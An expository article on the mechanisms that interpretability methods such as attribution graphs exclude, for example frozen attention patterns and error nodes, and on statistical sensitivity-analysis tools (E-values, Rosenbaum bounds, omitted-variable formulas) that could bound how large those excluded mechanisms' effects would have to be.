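# Bounding the effect of mechanisms an interpretability method cannot see

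## What do interpretability methods leave out?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour through its internal computation. Older explanation methods mostly link an output to the input features that influenced it. A mechanistic explanation identifies parts of the network, such as neurons, layers or learned features, and describes how one part affects the next to produce the output.

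Every interpretability method traces some parts of a model's computation and holds the others constant, discards them or has no way to represent them. The parts it doesn't trace are its *excluded mechanisms*. If an excluded mechanism produces much of the real effect, the explanation can mislead even though every number in it is correct. For example, attribution graphs, a method that the AI company Anthropic published in March 2025, depend for their precision on treating some of the network's computations as constants.

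### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a series of additions to that vector. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer takes a linear projection of the stream as its input and adds its result back to the stream. After the last layer, a linear map converts the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

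MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers alternate with attention layers. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting values, which are the layer's neurons, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. An attention layer moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads that run in parallel, and the layer adds their outputs together.

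Each head has two separable halves. The QK part (for query and key) compares the current position with every position up to it and converts the comparison scores into an attention pattern, a set of weights that sum to one and fix how much the head reads from each position. The OV part (for output and value) fixes what the head copies from a position once it reads there. In symbols, the output of a head at position i is

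Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · OV xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, OV is a fixed matrix, and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from i to j. The weights come from a softmax, a function that exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. That step is nonlinear. Once the weights are given, though, everything else in the head is linear, and Elhage and colleagues turned this into a thought experiment. Run the model once and record every attention pattern, then run it again with the recorded patterns pasted in. In a model that has only attention layers, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens. They call this freezing the attention patterns.

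The analysis sets aside another nonlinearity, layer normalisation. Before each layer, most transformers divide the residual stream by a measure of its size. That measure depends on the whole vector, so when one component grows, the others become smaller after the division.

### Ablation, patching and attribution

The direct way to find out whether a component matters is to change it and run the network again. Ablation does this by overwriting the component's activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes three versions: zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation with its average over a dataset, and interchange ablation with its value on a different input. Activation patching usually uses interchange ablation.

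Cirillo and colleagues tested a transformer that classifies sounds from their spectrograms. The model correctly labels one clip as a vacuum cleaner and another as rain. During the run on the rain clip, they replaced the MLP output in the first block with the value saved from the vacuum-cleaner run. The vacuum-cleaner logit rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the predicted label changed. The same swap in only the second or only the third block also changed the label. The layers after the patch run as usual on the altered values, so the experiment measures a *total effect*, which is the change in the output after an intervention when everything downstream is recomputed.

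Patching takes a separate run for every component, which is slow when there are millions of them. Attribution methods estimate the same quantity from a gradient. In attribution patching, the predicted change in a measure M (a logit, say) is

ΔM ≈ (∂M/∂f) · (f(x̃) − f(x))

where f(x) is the component's activation on the original input and f(x̃) its activation on the other one. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component at once. The formula is a first-order Taylor expansion, so it is exact only where the network responds linearly, and a large intervention can take the network well outside that range.

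### Building an attribution graph

Patching a component reveals that it matters, but little about what it represents or which other components it works through. Attribution graphs address both gaps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) applies it to the open Qwen-3 models. One prompt in the second paper ends with "Someone who handles financial records is", which the 14-billion-parameter model continues with "an". The graph for this prompt contains features for "accountant" that feed into features favouring "an". Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the model represents the coming noun before it produces the article.

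Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers use features as the units of analysis instead. To find them, they train a transcoder, a small auxiliary network that takes an MLP layer's input h and predicts that layer's output. It computes z = f(E h + b) and predicts the output as D z + c, where E, D, b and c are learned and f is a simple nonlinear function. Training penalises both prediction errors and activity in z, so that nearly all entries of z are zero on any one input. Each entry is a feature, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced transcoders to circuit analysis. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

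The choice of units is still open. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are closely related to transcoders. The paper traces circuits through the neurons directly.

Substituting the transcoders for the MLP layers gives a replacement model, which only roughly approximates the original. The best one that Ameisen and colleagues built for their 18-layer research model matched the original's most likely next token on about half of a set of test prompts that excluded the easiest cases. They therefore build a *local* replacement model for the prompt under study. At every MLP layer and token position, they add the reconstruction error (the real output minus the transcoder's prediction) as a constant. They also fix all attention patterns and normalisation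 denominators at their values from the original run. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on that one prompt.

The graph is a map of this fitted model. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the reconstruction errors and the output logits. The edge from a source feature s to a target t has the weight

edge(s → t) = aₛ × wₛₜ

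where aₛ is the activation of the source and wₛₜ adds up every linear route from s to t, whether straight along the residual stream or through the OV parts of the frozen heads. With invented numbers: if an "accountant" feature has activation 5 and its weight to a "say *an*" feature is 0.4, the edge is 2. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its total input before its activation function applies. The statement "feature A causes answer B" is then shorthand for a strong path of edges from A to the logit of B.

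This bookkeeping works only because of the freezing, as a short derivation shows (it is an illustration, not a published result). Suppose a feature with activation a, at position s, adds a·d to the residual stream there. By the product rule, the output of a later head at position i changes with a at the rate

αᵢₛ · OV d + Σⱼ (∂αᵢⱼ/∂a) · OV xⱼ

The first term is the extra content that the head copies, and the edge includes it. The second term comes from the head redistributing its attention, and its size depends on the content at every position the head can read from. If the edge included the second term too, the influence of a on the target would vary with a itself and with all the other features, so no list of separate contributions would add up to the total. Freezing the attention pattern sets the second term to zero, and freezing the normalisation denominators removes a similar term.

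### What the graph excludes

Attention patterns are the largest deliberate omission. Ameisen and colleagues write that their graphs capture the information that flows between positions "but not why the model moved that information". In one of their examples, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", yet the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that the word acts mainly on attention patterns. They also report that the omission makes the graph nearly useless for some prompts, including simple repetition of a name and multiple-choice questions.

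Freezing normalisation hides how a growing feature scales down the others. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is why their fitted models predict the direction of an intervention's effect much better than its size.

Reconstruction errors appear in the graph as error nodes. These have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward ends when it reaches one. How much of the computation they hide depends on the units used to build the graph. The replacement score is the share of a graph's influence that runs from input to output without coming from an error node. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from MLP neurons, and their replacement score is 1.0 when all the neurons are kept.

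Attribution graphs omit inactive features by default. If one feature suppresses another to zero activation, the suppressed feature has no edges, even if the model gave its answer because that feature was inactive.

The last group is the nodes that a researcher prunes using hand-set thresholds. The full graph can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the logits. To compute this influence, they take the absolute value of every edge, rescale so that the inputs to each node sum to one, and add up the strengths of all paths, which for the rescaled matrix A is the series A + A² + A³ + … They keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This cuts nodes roughly tenfold and edges roughly five-hundredfold. They describe the thresholds as arbitrary. For another acronym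 prompt, the graph has 55 nodes at the default setting and 236 at a threshold of 95%.

These exclusions are still standard. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe several independent re-implementations of the method, and newer work largely keeps the same constants. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) treats normalisation, attention and MLP nonlinearities as fixed, and prunes features at 80% and edges at 95%. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders and drawing graphs from them, also freezes attention and lists this as its first limitation.

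### Why an exact match proves little

The local replacement model matches the original model's output exactly on its prompt by construction, so the match is almost no evidence for the mechanism in the graph. The error term is the real MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction, so adding it to the prediction gives the real output even if the transcoder has random weights. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it everywhere else.

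Even a transcoder that predicts well, leaving little error to add back, may compute the right output differently from the original network. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives the example of sorting algorithms, many of which return the same sorted list by different steps. In a small demonstration in the same informal note, he trained transcoders to imitate a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately, with two neurons per input. On ordinary data, the transcoder recovered those neurons. He then made one data point, with ones in its first three coordinates and zeros elsewhere, recur in about 5% of the training data. The transcoder now developed a single feature that detects this point and produces the whole answer for it. The original network has no such feature, because it treats the three coordinates independently. The sparsity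 penalty causes this difference, since it is lower for one memorised feature than for three general ones.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a toy network that computes a Boolean function in several steps. The cross-layer transcoder replaces these steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that give the same behaviour.

Interventions are a better test than matching outputs, and Ameisen and colleagues ran many. When they ablated features one at a time on 20 prompts, the influence that the graph assigned between two features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing one on the other. This is good evidence about the paths in the graph. But they also held attention patterns at their original values during the perturbation experiments, so both the explanation and its test left out any mechanism that works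 by shifting attention. They note that, with attention frozen, an intervention is nearly certain to confirm the direct edges, and that the informative part is whether it has the predicted indirect effects.

### How strong would the missing part have to be?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists incompleteness as the first limitation of mechanistic explanations: it is hard to tell whether an identified computation is enough to produce the behaviour or does so only together with others. One can still try to quantify how strong an excluded mechanism would have to be to overturn a claim such as "feature A causes answer B".

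An invented example illustrates such a number. A head at the final position attends to position 1 with weight 0.75 and to position 2 with weight 0.25. With an attention weight of 1, the content of position 1 would add 4 to the logit of B, and the content of position 2 would add nothing, so the head contributes 0.75 × 4 = 3. Feature A is at position 1 and supplies 1 of those 4 units.

If A is removed while attention stays frozen, the head contributes 0.75 × 3 = 2.25, so the logit falls by 0.75. This is the *frozen-attention effect*, which the graph shows. If A also helped draw the head's attention to position 1, and the weight there drops to 0.25 without it, the head contributes only 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the total effect is a fall of 2.25. The difference of 1.5 is the *attention-routed effect*. In this case the graph gives the right direction but understates the size of the total effect by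 a factor of three.

Suppose instead that A was pulling attention away from position 1, so that removing A raises the weight there to almost 1. The head then still contributes almost 3, and removing A changes almost nothing. The graph is identical in both cases. The claim that A supports B fails once A's effect through attention is as large as its effect with attention frozen and opposite in sign. Here, a shift of a quarter of one head's attention is enough.

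This kind of error differs from random error, which is also common in interpretability research. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied methods that average importance scores over a dataset and keep the highest-scoring connections as a circuit. They resampled the dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the procedure each time. Across the models and tasks they tried, two circuits found this way shared on average only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. Some of that instability is sampling noise, which a larger dataset would reduce. They distinguish this noise from non-identifiability, where the observations are not enough to determine a single circuit "even with infinite samples".

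Excluding a mechanism causes a systematic error, which more data does not reduce. Computing the graph for a single prompt involves no sampling, so repeating the computation gives the same edges. Averaging the edge from A to B over ten thousand prompts would give a very precise estimate of the average frozen-attention effect, but it would not narrow the gap between that estimate and the average total effect.

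## How do statisticians bound the effect of a cause they did not measure?

Epidemiologists and economists have worked for decades on errors that more data does not reduce. Much of their evidence comes from observational studies, in which nobody assigns the exposure (such as smoking or a medical treatment) at random. Smokers differ from non-smokers in many ways besides smoking. Statisticians call a difference that affects both the exposure and the outcome a confounder. Researchers can adjust for the confounders they have measured, but unmeasured confounders still bias the estimate.

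This error can reverse a conclusion. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017) give the example of beta carotene in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*. A 1990 review of observational data concluded that carotenoids in the diet reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found 18% more lung cancer among men who received beta carotene than among those who did not. The most likely explanation is that people who take supplements tend to be healthier and better off to begin with.

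Statisticians use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to change their conclusion. The analysis does not identify the cause, so they still have to argue about whether one that strong exists.

### Cornfield's argument about smoking

In 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues argued in 1959 that if smoking itself did nothing, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody knew of a trait like that.

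A short calculation shows why. Suppose that smoking has no effect, and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by γ. A share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers carry it. The ratio of the two groups' risks is then

(1 + (γ − 1)p₁) / (1 + (γ − 1)p₀)

This ratio rises with γ but never exceeds p₁/p₀. If half of smokers and a tenth of non-smokers carry the gene, it can produce a risk ratio of at most 5, even if it makes cancer almost certain. With γ = 10, the ratio is 2.9.

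Ding and VanderWeele (2015) point out in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* that the argument has three restrictions. It covers a single confounder that is either present or absent. It assumes that the confounder and the exposure do not modify each other's effects. And it addresses only whether the confounder could explain the whole association, not how much of the effect would remain if the confounder were weaker.

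### The bounding factor and the E-value

Ding and VanderWeele removed all three restrictions. They describe the confounder, or any collection of confounders, by two sensitivity parameters. RR_EU is the largest ratio by which any level of the confounder is more common among exposed people than among unexposed people. RR_UD is the largest ratio by which the confounder can change the risk of the outcome within either group. The true risk ratio is then at least the observed one divided by the bounding factor

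B = (RR_EU × RR_UD) / (RR_EU + RR_UD − 1)

The bound is sharp, meaning that for any pair of values one can construct a confounder that reaches it.

In a historical study of smoking, the observed risk ratio was 10.73. By Cornfield's condition, a confounder can explain the association away only if its risk ratios with smoking and with the outcome are both at least 10.73. A confounder that just meets this condition is still too weak, because its bounding factor is only 5.63, so a risk ratio of at least 10.73/5.63 = 1.91 would remain.

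To find the strength that would be enough, set both parameters to the same value g and solve g²/(2g − 1) = RR. The solution is

g = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

which VanderWeele and Ding later named the E-value. For 10.73 it is 20.95. The same formula applied to the lower end of the confidence interval, 8.02, gives 15.52.

The E-value is one point on a curve of pairs of confounder strengths that are just large enough to explain an association. At that point the two strengths are equal, but elsewhere on the curve they can be very unequal. For an observed risk ratio of 3, the E-value is 5.45. A confounder with strengths of 5.5 and 3.1 has one strength above the E-value and both above Cornfield's threshold of 3, yet its bounding factor is 2.24, so it can't fully explain the association. If one strength stays at 3.1, the other has to reach 63.

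Ding and VanderWeele explain that their paper's title can be misread. The inequality holds without assumptions about the confounder's structure, but any claim that the real confounders fall below some strength is an assumption that the data cannot test.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski took the opposite starting point and assumed nothing about the confounder's strength. Suppose that an outcome lies between 0 and 1, that a share p of people received a treatment, and that the average outcome was y₁ among them and y₀ among everyone else. To know the average effect of the treatment, one also needs two averages that nobody observed: what would have happened to the treated people without it, and to the untreated people with it. A worst-case bound lets each of these take any value from 0 to 1. The average effect then lies between

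p·y₁ − (1 − p)·y₀ − p  and  p·y₁ − (1 − p)·y₀ + (1 − p)

The range of possible effects is always exactly 1 wide and always includes zero. The data halve the original range of −1 to 1, but they can never establish whether the treatment helps or harms.

Data on right heart catheterisation, a procedure for monitoring critically ill patients, show how wide the range is. *confoundvis* (Hait, 2026) analyses 5,735 patients, of whom 2,184 had the procedure within 24 hours. Of those who had it, 38.0% died within 30 days, compared with 30.6% of the rest. Applying the formulas to these figures (our calculation, for illustration) gives a range from 43 fewer deaths per 100 patients to 57 more.

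Such bounds are useful as an outer limit. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) introduces them as the simpler idea behind one form of sensitivity analysis, which narrows the range by restricting the unobserved averages. How quickly the range widens again depends on the restriction. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (Jun and Zincenko, 2026) restricts the number of hidden types of people in the population. In well-known data on a job-training programme, a standard regression, which amounts to assuming one type, puts the effect at about 0.07. Assuming two types gives an effect of either 0.28 or 0.56, and assuming three or more already gives a version of Manski's range.

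### Limiting how unequal the exposure can be

Paul Rosenbaum's model limits how much a hidden cause can influence who receives the exposure. It assumes that the odds of exposure for two people with the same measured characteristics differ by at most a factor of Γ (gamma). Frauen, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *A Neural Framework for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis*, write this condition as an odds ratio between 1/Γ and Γ for any two values of the hidden variable. Setting Γ = 1 assumes no hidden confounding.

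The model suits studies that match each exposed person with a similar unexposed one. Within a pair, the probability that a particular member is the exposed one must lie between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ). Suppose the exposed person has the worse outcome in 16 of 20 pairs. If exposure has no effect and Γ = 1, the exposed person has the worse outcome in each pair with probability 0.5, and the probability of 16 or more such pairs is 0.006. At Γ = 1.5, the probability for each pair can be as high as 0.6, which raises the probability of 16 or more to as much as 0.051. The result therefore stops being significant at the 5% level when Γ is just under 1.5, which is its tipping point. Real studies can have higher tipping points, and Hait reports one of 3.87 for matched data on welders.

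Zhiqiang Tan's marginal sensitivity model changes the comparison. It takes a person's odds of exposure given the measured characteristics alone, and assumes that the odds given the hidden variable as well differ from these by at most a factor Λ (lambda). This suits studies that use weights. Suppose that a researcher wants the average outcome that a whole population would have under treatment, but sees it only for those who were treated. A treated person whose chance of treatment was e gets the weight 1/e, and so also stands in for similar people who went untreated. If a hidden cause also influenced treatment, e is wrong and so is the weight. Under Tan's model the correct weight is

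1 + z · (1 − e)/e, with z anywhere between 1/Λ and Λ

and each person can have a different z. At z = 1 this is the ordinary weight.

The possible answers range from the smallest to the largest weighted average that these weights allow. A weighted average is one linear function of the weights divided by another, so finding its extremes is a linear fractional programme. Zhao and colleagues show that the average is largest when every outcome above some cut-off gets the largest allowed z and every outcome below it gets the smallest, because adding weight to an outcome raises the average only if that outcome is above the average. The cut-off is not known in advance, but once the outcomes are sorted there are only as many candidates as data points, so a computer can try them all.

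In another invented example, four outcomes, 10, 7, 3 and 0, each have e = 1/2. The ordinary weights are all 2 and the average is 5. With Λ = 2, each weight can lie anywhere between 1.5 and 3. Giving the top outcome a weight of 3 and the rest 1.5 produces an average of 6. Giving the top two a weight of 3 produces 6.17, and giving it to the top three produces 5.71, so the maximum is 6.17. By symmetry the minimum is 3.83. The conclusion that the true average exceeds 3.5 has its tipping point at Λ = 2.5. As Λ grows without limit, the range approaches the worst-case bound of 0 to 10. An attention head also outputs a weighted average, so the same optimisation applies when its weights can vary.

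The range above does not include sampling error. To include it, Zhao and colleagues resample the data many times and recompute both ends of the range each time. The new range runs from a low percentile of the lower ends to a high percentile of the upper ends.

### Omitted variables in a regression

Social scientists often estimate effects by linear regression, and for this case Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett published a convenient formula in 2020. It describes the omitted variable by two shares of variance. R²_D is the share of the variation in the exposure, left over after the measured covariates, that the omitted variable explains. R²_Y is the share of the variation in the outcome that it explains after the covariates and the exposure. The size of the bias is

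√( R²_Y · R²_D / (1 − R²_D) ) × (residual spread of outcome / residual spread of exposure)

where spread means standard deviation. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) calls the square root the bias factor and the ratio after it a scale correction. The formula is exact for linear regression, and it also covers several omitted variables acting together if the two shares refer to their joint explanatory power.

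Cinelli and Hazlett summarise the result with a robustness value: the strength, equal for both shares, at which the bias would cancel the whole estimate. Let R² be the share of the outcome's residual variation that the exposure explains, and let f² = R²/(1 − R²). The bias cancels the estimate when the bias factor equals f. Setting both shares to RV turns this into RV² = f²(1 − RV), so

RV = ½ ( √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² )

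In their main example, Cinelli and Hazlett study whether people physically harmed in the violence in Darfur, in western Sudan, came to hold different attitudes towards peace. The robustness value is 0.139, which means an omitted variable would have to explain about 14% of the remaining variation in both harm and attitudes to reduce the estimate to zero. Hait adds that statistical significance disappears at 0.076.

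To judge whether 14% is a lot, Cinelli and Hazlett used gender as a benchmark, because the militia treated men and women differently and gender strongly influences attitudes in these data. *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) reworks the comparison. A confounder as closely related to harm as gender is would explain 1.0% of the residual variation in harm. To bring the estimate to zero, it would need to explain 2.3%, even if it also explained all the remaining variation in attitudes. This rules out a confounder like gender as the whole explanation, but not a much stronger one that nobody recorded.

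### Hidden causes of a mediator

Researchers sometimes want to know how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) discusses an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version presented the rally as a free speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. The public-order version lowered tolerance of the Klan by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, and a standard analysis attributed 0.51 points of that drop to a change in how much students valued public order.

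The experimenters assigned the reports at random, but they could not assign the students' attitudes. If something else affects both the attitude and the tolerance, the 0.51 is biased even though the experiment itself was sound. In a linear model with treatment T, mediator M and outcome Y,

M = α₂ + β₂T + ε₂
Y = α₃ + β₃T + γM + ε₃

a hidden common cause of M and Y makes the error terms ε₂ and ε₃ correlate. Imai and colleagues use this correlation, ρ (rho), as the sensitivity parameter. They prove that for a given ρ the mediated effect is

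(β₂σ₁/σ₂) · [ ρ̃ − ρ √((1 − ρ̃²)/(1 − ρ²)) ]

The other symbols are estimated from the data by regressing the outcome and the mediator separately on the treatment alone. σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of residuals, and ρ̃ is the correlation between them. The effect is zero exactly when ρ = ρ̃, so finding the tipping point requires no search. Working back from the published means and standard deviations gives ρ̃ ≈ −0.67 for this experiment. This is a demanding threshold, because a single hidden cause would have to explain about two thirds of the unexplained variation in both the attitude and the tolerance, and push them in opposite directions.

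Imai and colleagues worry in particular about political ideology, since conservatives tend to care more about public order and are in some cases more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. A cause that raises both variables makes ρ positive. By the formula, the true mediated effect would be larger than the estimate, so this confounder could not explain the finding away.

The method assumes that relationships are linear, that the treatment is randomly assigned, and that hidden causes precede the treatment. It therefore does not cover hidden variables that the treatment changes. It also has no useful worst-case bound, because the mediated effect can be any number if ρ can be anything between −1 and 1.

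### A common procedure

All of these tools except Manski's follow the same steps. The researcher chooses a measure of the missing cause's strength, then computes the range of answers compatible with the data at each assumed strength. With no hidden confounding, the range is a single estimate. It widens as the assumed strength grows, and the tipping point is the strength at which it first includes an answer that would change the conclusion. The researcher then argues whether a real cause could be that strong.

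| Tool | Sensitivity parameter | Value for no confounding | Tipping point in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding factor | Risk ratios with exposure and outcome | 1 | 20.95 for both (smoking) |
| Rosenbaum's model | Γ, odds ratio of exposure between two similar people | 1 | 3.87 (welders) |
| Marginal sensitivity model | Λ, odds ratio of exposure with and without the hidden variable | 1 | 2.5 (invented data) |
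| Omitted-variable formula | Shares of residual variation explained | 0 | 0.139 for both (Darfur) |
| Mediation analysis | ρ, correlation of error terms | 0 | About −0.67 (news reports) |

The numbers in the last column are on different scales, so they can't be used to rank the studies. Hait's software runs several of these analyses on one dataset and, for the same reason, does not rank them.

The tipping point also depends on which conclusion is at stake. After adjustment for 72 columns of covariates, catheterisation was associated with 6.3 more deaths per 100 patients. Hait considered a hidden condition present in 40% of patients who had the procedure and 20% of the others. The condition would have to multiply the odds of death by 6.37 to bring the difference to zero. If the smallest difference that would matter to doctors is two extra deaths per 100, an odds ratio of 3.39 would be enough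 to reduce the estimate to two. If the condition were instead present in 30% of patients who had the procedure and 20% of the others, the required odds ratios would be about 700 and 14. A tipping point is therefore hard to interpret if the report doesn't give the scenario behind it.

*Sense and Sensitivity Analysis* (Veitch and Zaveri, 2020) introduces the Austen plot. One axis shows how much the confounder influences who gets the treatment, and the other shows how much of the remaining variation in the outcome it explains. A curve joins all the pairs of strengths that would produce a chosen amount of bias, and dots mark the strengths of the measured covariates. The method needs only the predictions of a model the researcher has already fitted, which can be a neural network. In a study of blood-pressure drugs, the estimated effect was about 2 units. The dot for age lies close to the curve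 for a bias of 2, and all the other dots fall short of the curve. A doctor who thinks the study could have missed a confounder as strong as age should doubt the result.

### Judging whether a strength is plausible

The mathematics of these tools is mostly uncontroversial, but there are disputes about the final step, deciding whether the tipping point is high.

Critics object to the E-value in particular because it is so easy to compute. It depends only on the risk ratio, so two studies with the same risk ratio get the same E-value even if one adjusted for fifty covariates and the other for none. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (Xiang, Zhang and Feng, 2026) collects eleven E-values from four published studies whose researchers interpreted the number loosely. One study reported a value of 1.83 for household smoking and lung fibrosis, and concluded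 that confounding was not a very plausible explanation for any of the associations it found. Another reported values from 1.32 to 1.92 for weight loss and back pain and called its results "moderately robust". A study of Alzheimer's drugs reported values between 1.32 and 1.39 and drew no conclusion from them.

*A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) objects that calling an E-value large or small often has no formal basis in probability, and proposes converting the threshold into a probability. The result is easier to read, but it requires a prior distribution for the strength of the confounder, and the data provide little evidence about which prior is right. In 2015, Ding and VanderWeele had already recommended a table of corrected estimates over many pairs of strengths, including extreme ones, though they considered single thresholds a useful heuristic.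 At a minimum, they recommend reporting one threshold for the estimate and another for its confidence limit.

A finding can look fragile or fairly solid depending on which effects of the omitted variables the analysis limits, and this choice can matter as much as the cut-off. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) measures the importance of omitted variables relative to the measured ones. For a survey question about cutting spending on the poor, if the analysis limits only the omitted variables' effect on the exposure, the conclusion fails once they are about 3% as important as the measured ones. If the analysis also limits their effect on the outcome, the tipping point rises to 54%.

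Researchers also disagree about whether a sensitivity parameter needs a real-world meaning. As Jun and Zincenko describe the debate, Rosenbaum and some economists hold that it does not always need one, because the baseline model may be wrong for reasons that nobody can specify. Jun and Zincenko side with the economist James Heckman, who argued for parameters with an economic interpretation. They argue that it is difficult to judge whether a deviation is plausible without knowing what it represents.

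Researchers most often give a parameter such a meaning by comparing it with measured covariates, but there are several objections to this. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) repeats a standard warning that the bias from measured variables need not reveal anything about the bias from unmeasured ones. The benchmark can also be too low. If a dataset contains income, postcode and education, each looks weak because it adds little once the others are in the model, but together they may be a strong confounder. Veitch and Zaveri therefore recommend measuring the influence of such variables as a group. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) points out that researchers can define the relative importance of measured and unmeasured variables in many ways, each leading to a different robustness check. Under some definitions, the result depends on which covariates the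 researchers happened to record.

Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding*, identify a subtler problem. They simulated two studies with similar estimates and nearly equal robustness values, 0.833 and 0.838. In one of them, the measured covariate predicts the exposure much more strongly. Suppose that this covariate X is only a noisy stand-in for the real confounder, as recorded income is for a person's social position. After adjustment for X, the bias that remains in the effect of the exposure A is

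γ · Var(noise in X) · b / (Var(A)(1 − R²))

where γ is now the effect of the real confounder on the outcome, and b and R² come from a regression of A on X. The stronger the link between the exposure and the stand-in, for a given amount of remaining variation in the exposure, the larger the leftover bias. The robustness value does not register this, since it depends only on how much of the outcome the exposure explains. It is still correct as a threshold, but a real confounder is more likely to reach it in one study than in the other.

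Dalal and colleagues argue that a new observational study of smoking and lung cancer would be more exposed to confounding than Cornfield's evidence was, because smoking has become more closely tied to social position. In US survey data from 1971 to 1974, age, race, education and poverty predicted smoking only weakly. Given one smoker and one non-smoker, a model using these variables rated the smoker as more likely to smoke 61% of the time for men and 65% for women. By 2015–16 the figure was about 70% for both. The ratio b/(Var(A)(1 − R²)) for the poverty index rose far more steeply, but it depends on the index's units, so the comparison is valid only if both surveys use the same scale.

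Some researchers try to learn about the missing causes from the data instead of picking a benchmark. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) examines periods before a treatment began, when any apparent effect must be due to confounding, and considers whether later confounding could be stronger. Loh and Vansteelandt (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding via Effect Extrapolation*, remove measured covariates from the adjustment one at a time, record how the estimate changes, and extend the trend to unmeasured covariates. When they tried this on a randomised trial of an AIDS treatment, the estimate barely moved, as it should when there is no confounding. The extrapolation requires every confounder to have had some chance of being recorded, so the trend provides no information about a cause that the researchers had no means of measuring.

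## Can these tools be used on a network that can be rerun at will?

Epidemiologists use sensitivity analysis because they can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug, or go back and record a variable that a survey left out. Researchers with access to a model's weights can run the same prompt with and without a feature, and record whatever they like during each run. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that they need sensitivity analysis at all.

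### The objection

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats a network's computation graph as the full causal graph from input to output. Researchers can read every variable in that graph and set it to any value. The computation is deterministic, so the same prompt gives the same logits each time, apart from tiny rounding differences.

Suppose a researcher sets feature A to zero and reruns the prompt. A confounder has to influence both the exposure and the outcome, but the researcher alone set the exposure, so there is no confounding. The change in the logit is therefore the exact total effect of removing A on that prompt, with no sampling error. If the method froze the attention patterns, the researcher can recompute them in one more forward pass and measure how much the freezing mattered, rather than assume a strength for it.

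This argument is correct for a single intervention on an open model. An E-value for a measured ablation effect would be meaningless, because a hidden cause could not have influenced the exposure. The argument is much weaker when a researcher wants to know about many parts at once, what those parts do, or a model that only its developer can run.

### What stays uncertain

There are far more possible interventions than anyone can run. Mueller and colleagues point out that a researcher can test every neuron individually, but that n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations. Attribution graphs have the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token position, so a prompt of 20 tokens has around 2,000. Removing each feature in turn takes about 2,000 runs, removing each pair takes about 2 million, and there are far too many larger groups to test. In practice,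 researchers test a few groups and rely on the graph for the rest. Longer outputs make this worse. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, most circuit-discovery methods explain a single token, and it remains hard to summarise a computation that spans many tokens.

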